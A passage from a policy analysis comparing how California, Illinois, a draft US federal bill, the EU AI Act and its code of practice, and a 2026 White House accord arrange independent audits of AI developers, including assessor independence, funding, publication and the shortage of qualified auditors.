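A federal proposal combines the Californian and Illinois approaches. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft with a section on independent verification. According to a summary in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and have the power to suspend them. Large developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year.

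Under the draft, the IVO would judge whether a developer's framework is adequate as well as whether the developer follows it. That would address the main weakness in the Illinois law, because an IVO could object to a poor benchmark or a threshold set too high. It would also require much more judgement, and two competent IVOs might disagree about the same framework. The centre would therefore need some way to compare their decisions, as Ofqual compares exam boards' grades.

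If Congress passed such a law, Illinois could let developers comply with it instead of the state's own rules. The federal requirements would have to be at least substantially equivalent, including independent audits.

### Europe's notified bodies and code of practice

The EU's AI Act takes its system of outside assessment from older product safety laws. Organisations called notified bodies already check many medical devices and machines before they go on sale. National authorities designate these bodies and can withdraw the designation. Under the AI Act, a notified body may not do consultancy work that conflicts with its assessments. It must also be independent of the company it assesses and of that company's competitors, whereas the Illinois law does not address ties to competitors.

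Most high-risk AI systems don't need a notified body, however. The developer of a hiring tool, for example, can assess its own compliance. Outside assessment is mainly required for biometric systems whose developers haven't fully applied official European standards, and for AI in products that already need an outside check. The notified body examines the developer's quality management and technical documents, and must run its own tests if the developer's tests are unsatisfactory. A developer that needs a certificate can't legally sell the system in the EU without one, which gives the assessment more force than any of the American audits.

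The duties for uses such as biometrics and hiring were originally to take effect in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first group until December 2027 at the latest and the second until August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under separate rules. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The code's safety chapter covers models that could pose systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. Signatories must test these models themselves and also appoint qualified independent evaluators to test them.

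The code exempts a developer from using outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is a realistic response to a shortage of evaluators, but a developer that sets unattractive terms could get no applicants and so qualify for it. The Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models from August 2026.

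### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
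2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the auditors and from the teams running the controls.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

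It originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies and a government task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The deadline for hiring an auditor is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor might check, and there is no deadline for the auditor to finish.

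Desai (2026; not the Desai who wrote the benchmark study) says in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She argues that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from stricter rules on who may do this work. Her description of the gap is still fair, because the December list, as Stan reports it, commits each company only to hire an external auditor.

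The accord's wording allows an "auditor or evaluator", so Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to count the outside evaluators they already have. Those evaluators mostly study models and their risks, while a conventional auditor checks whether a company's controls work as described. Desai points out that these jobs need different skills and that neither background qualifies someone for all of the work. A company that hired only an accounting firm, or only a group of model testers, could meet the deadline and leave much of its safety system unexamined.

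### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who must be assessed | Who may assess | Who pays | What is published | What the result changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | Nobody | IVOs designated by the state | The assessed company may pay market rates | The criteria for IVOs; no duty to publish assessments | The fact of an audit is relevant in court but not conclusive |
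| California AB 1405 (from 2029) | Nobody under this law | Registered auditors, with an exemption from some rules for accountants | The assessed company may pay reasonable fees | Auditors' registration details, but not their reports | Nothing automatic; misconduct can cost the auditor its registration |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developers with large models and revenue above $500 million | A competent third party chosen by the developer | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | Can expose violations that carry penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
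| EU notified bodies | Some biometric systems and regulated products | Bodies designated by national authorities | The developer | Certificate details for some systems, in an EU database | Whether the product can go on sale |
| EU code of practice | Signatories' models with systemic risk, with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | The developer appoints the evaluator | A summary where needed; fuller reports go to the EU's AI Office | The developer's decision on whether the risk is acceptable |
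| US federal draft | Large frontier developers | IVOs licensed by a federal centre | The developer retains the IVO | Periodic summaries of findings across companies | Possible referral to the Attorney General |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | An "auditor or evaluator" | Each company hires its own | No public report among the listed commitments | The company is supposed to fix the problems |

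In all of these regimes, the assessed company normally chooses its assessor. None has adopted the central funding pool or random assignment used in the Gujarat experiment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators and a possible licensing system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory third-party testing of powerful models and for blocking the release of those that fail.

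### Are these rules premature?

Industry groups opposed the Californian bills from an early stage. The Business Software Alliance, the software industry's main lobby group, opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 in *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). In a separate letter, which the Assembly committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations described the AI auditing profession as "virtually non-existent". They argued that the field lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and enough resources for complex audits.

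Supporters draw the opposite conclusion from the same shortage. The Alliance for Secure AI told the committee that no reliable standards existed for who is qualified to test advanced systems, and that the state should therefore create some. The committee came close to agreeing in its own analysis. It noted that several earlier Californian bills had lost their audit requirements or failed, and suggested that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards.

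The shortage of competent auditors is a better argument against requiring audits than against setting criteria for auditors. If a state requires audits before there are enough competent people to do them, the audits will probably be weak. Publishing criteria two years in advance gives firms time to train staff and universities some idea of what to teach. California's timetable mostly avoids the problem the industry groups described, although its criteria could still entrench poor methods if the agency rarely revises them.

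The version of SB 813 that the committee considered in July would have created a state commission to write two levels of safety standards for AI systems. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that its seven members could have the expertise to do this for fields as different as healthcare and transport, and pointed out that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. Lawmakers removed the commission and both levels of standards. The agency will now mainly judge auditors, so two IVOs could hold the same chatbot to different standards and both keep their designation.

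TechNet, a technology association, warned that companies would face conflicting state rules, citing proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. The final laws partly address this. California's agency must align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and accept work done for similar requirements, and Illinois allows for a federal substitute. But these provisions don't require Illinois to accept a Californian IVO, or California to accept an auditor that a developer chose for Illinois.

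The size of the shortage depends on how many companies need audits. METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. If ten developers came under the Illinois law and each audit took that long, about six people working full-time could do them all in a year. A thorough audit might take five times as much work, since METR was studying only one question. Ten audits of that size would take about 30 people, nearly as many as METR employs.

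Illinois could therefore probably find enough auditors for a few very large developers, although the accord, the EU's code and the companies themselves all draw on the same small group. Finding enough to audit every company with a hiring tool or a medical chatbot each year would be harder. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's warning about neglected harms is relevant to the narrower scope. The Illinois law concentrates on disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so an auditor could spend months at a company without examining whether its model gives patients bad advice.
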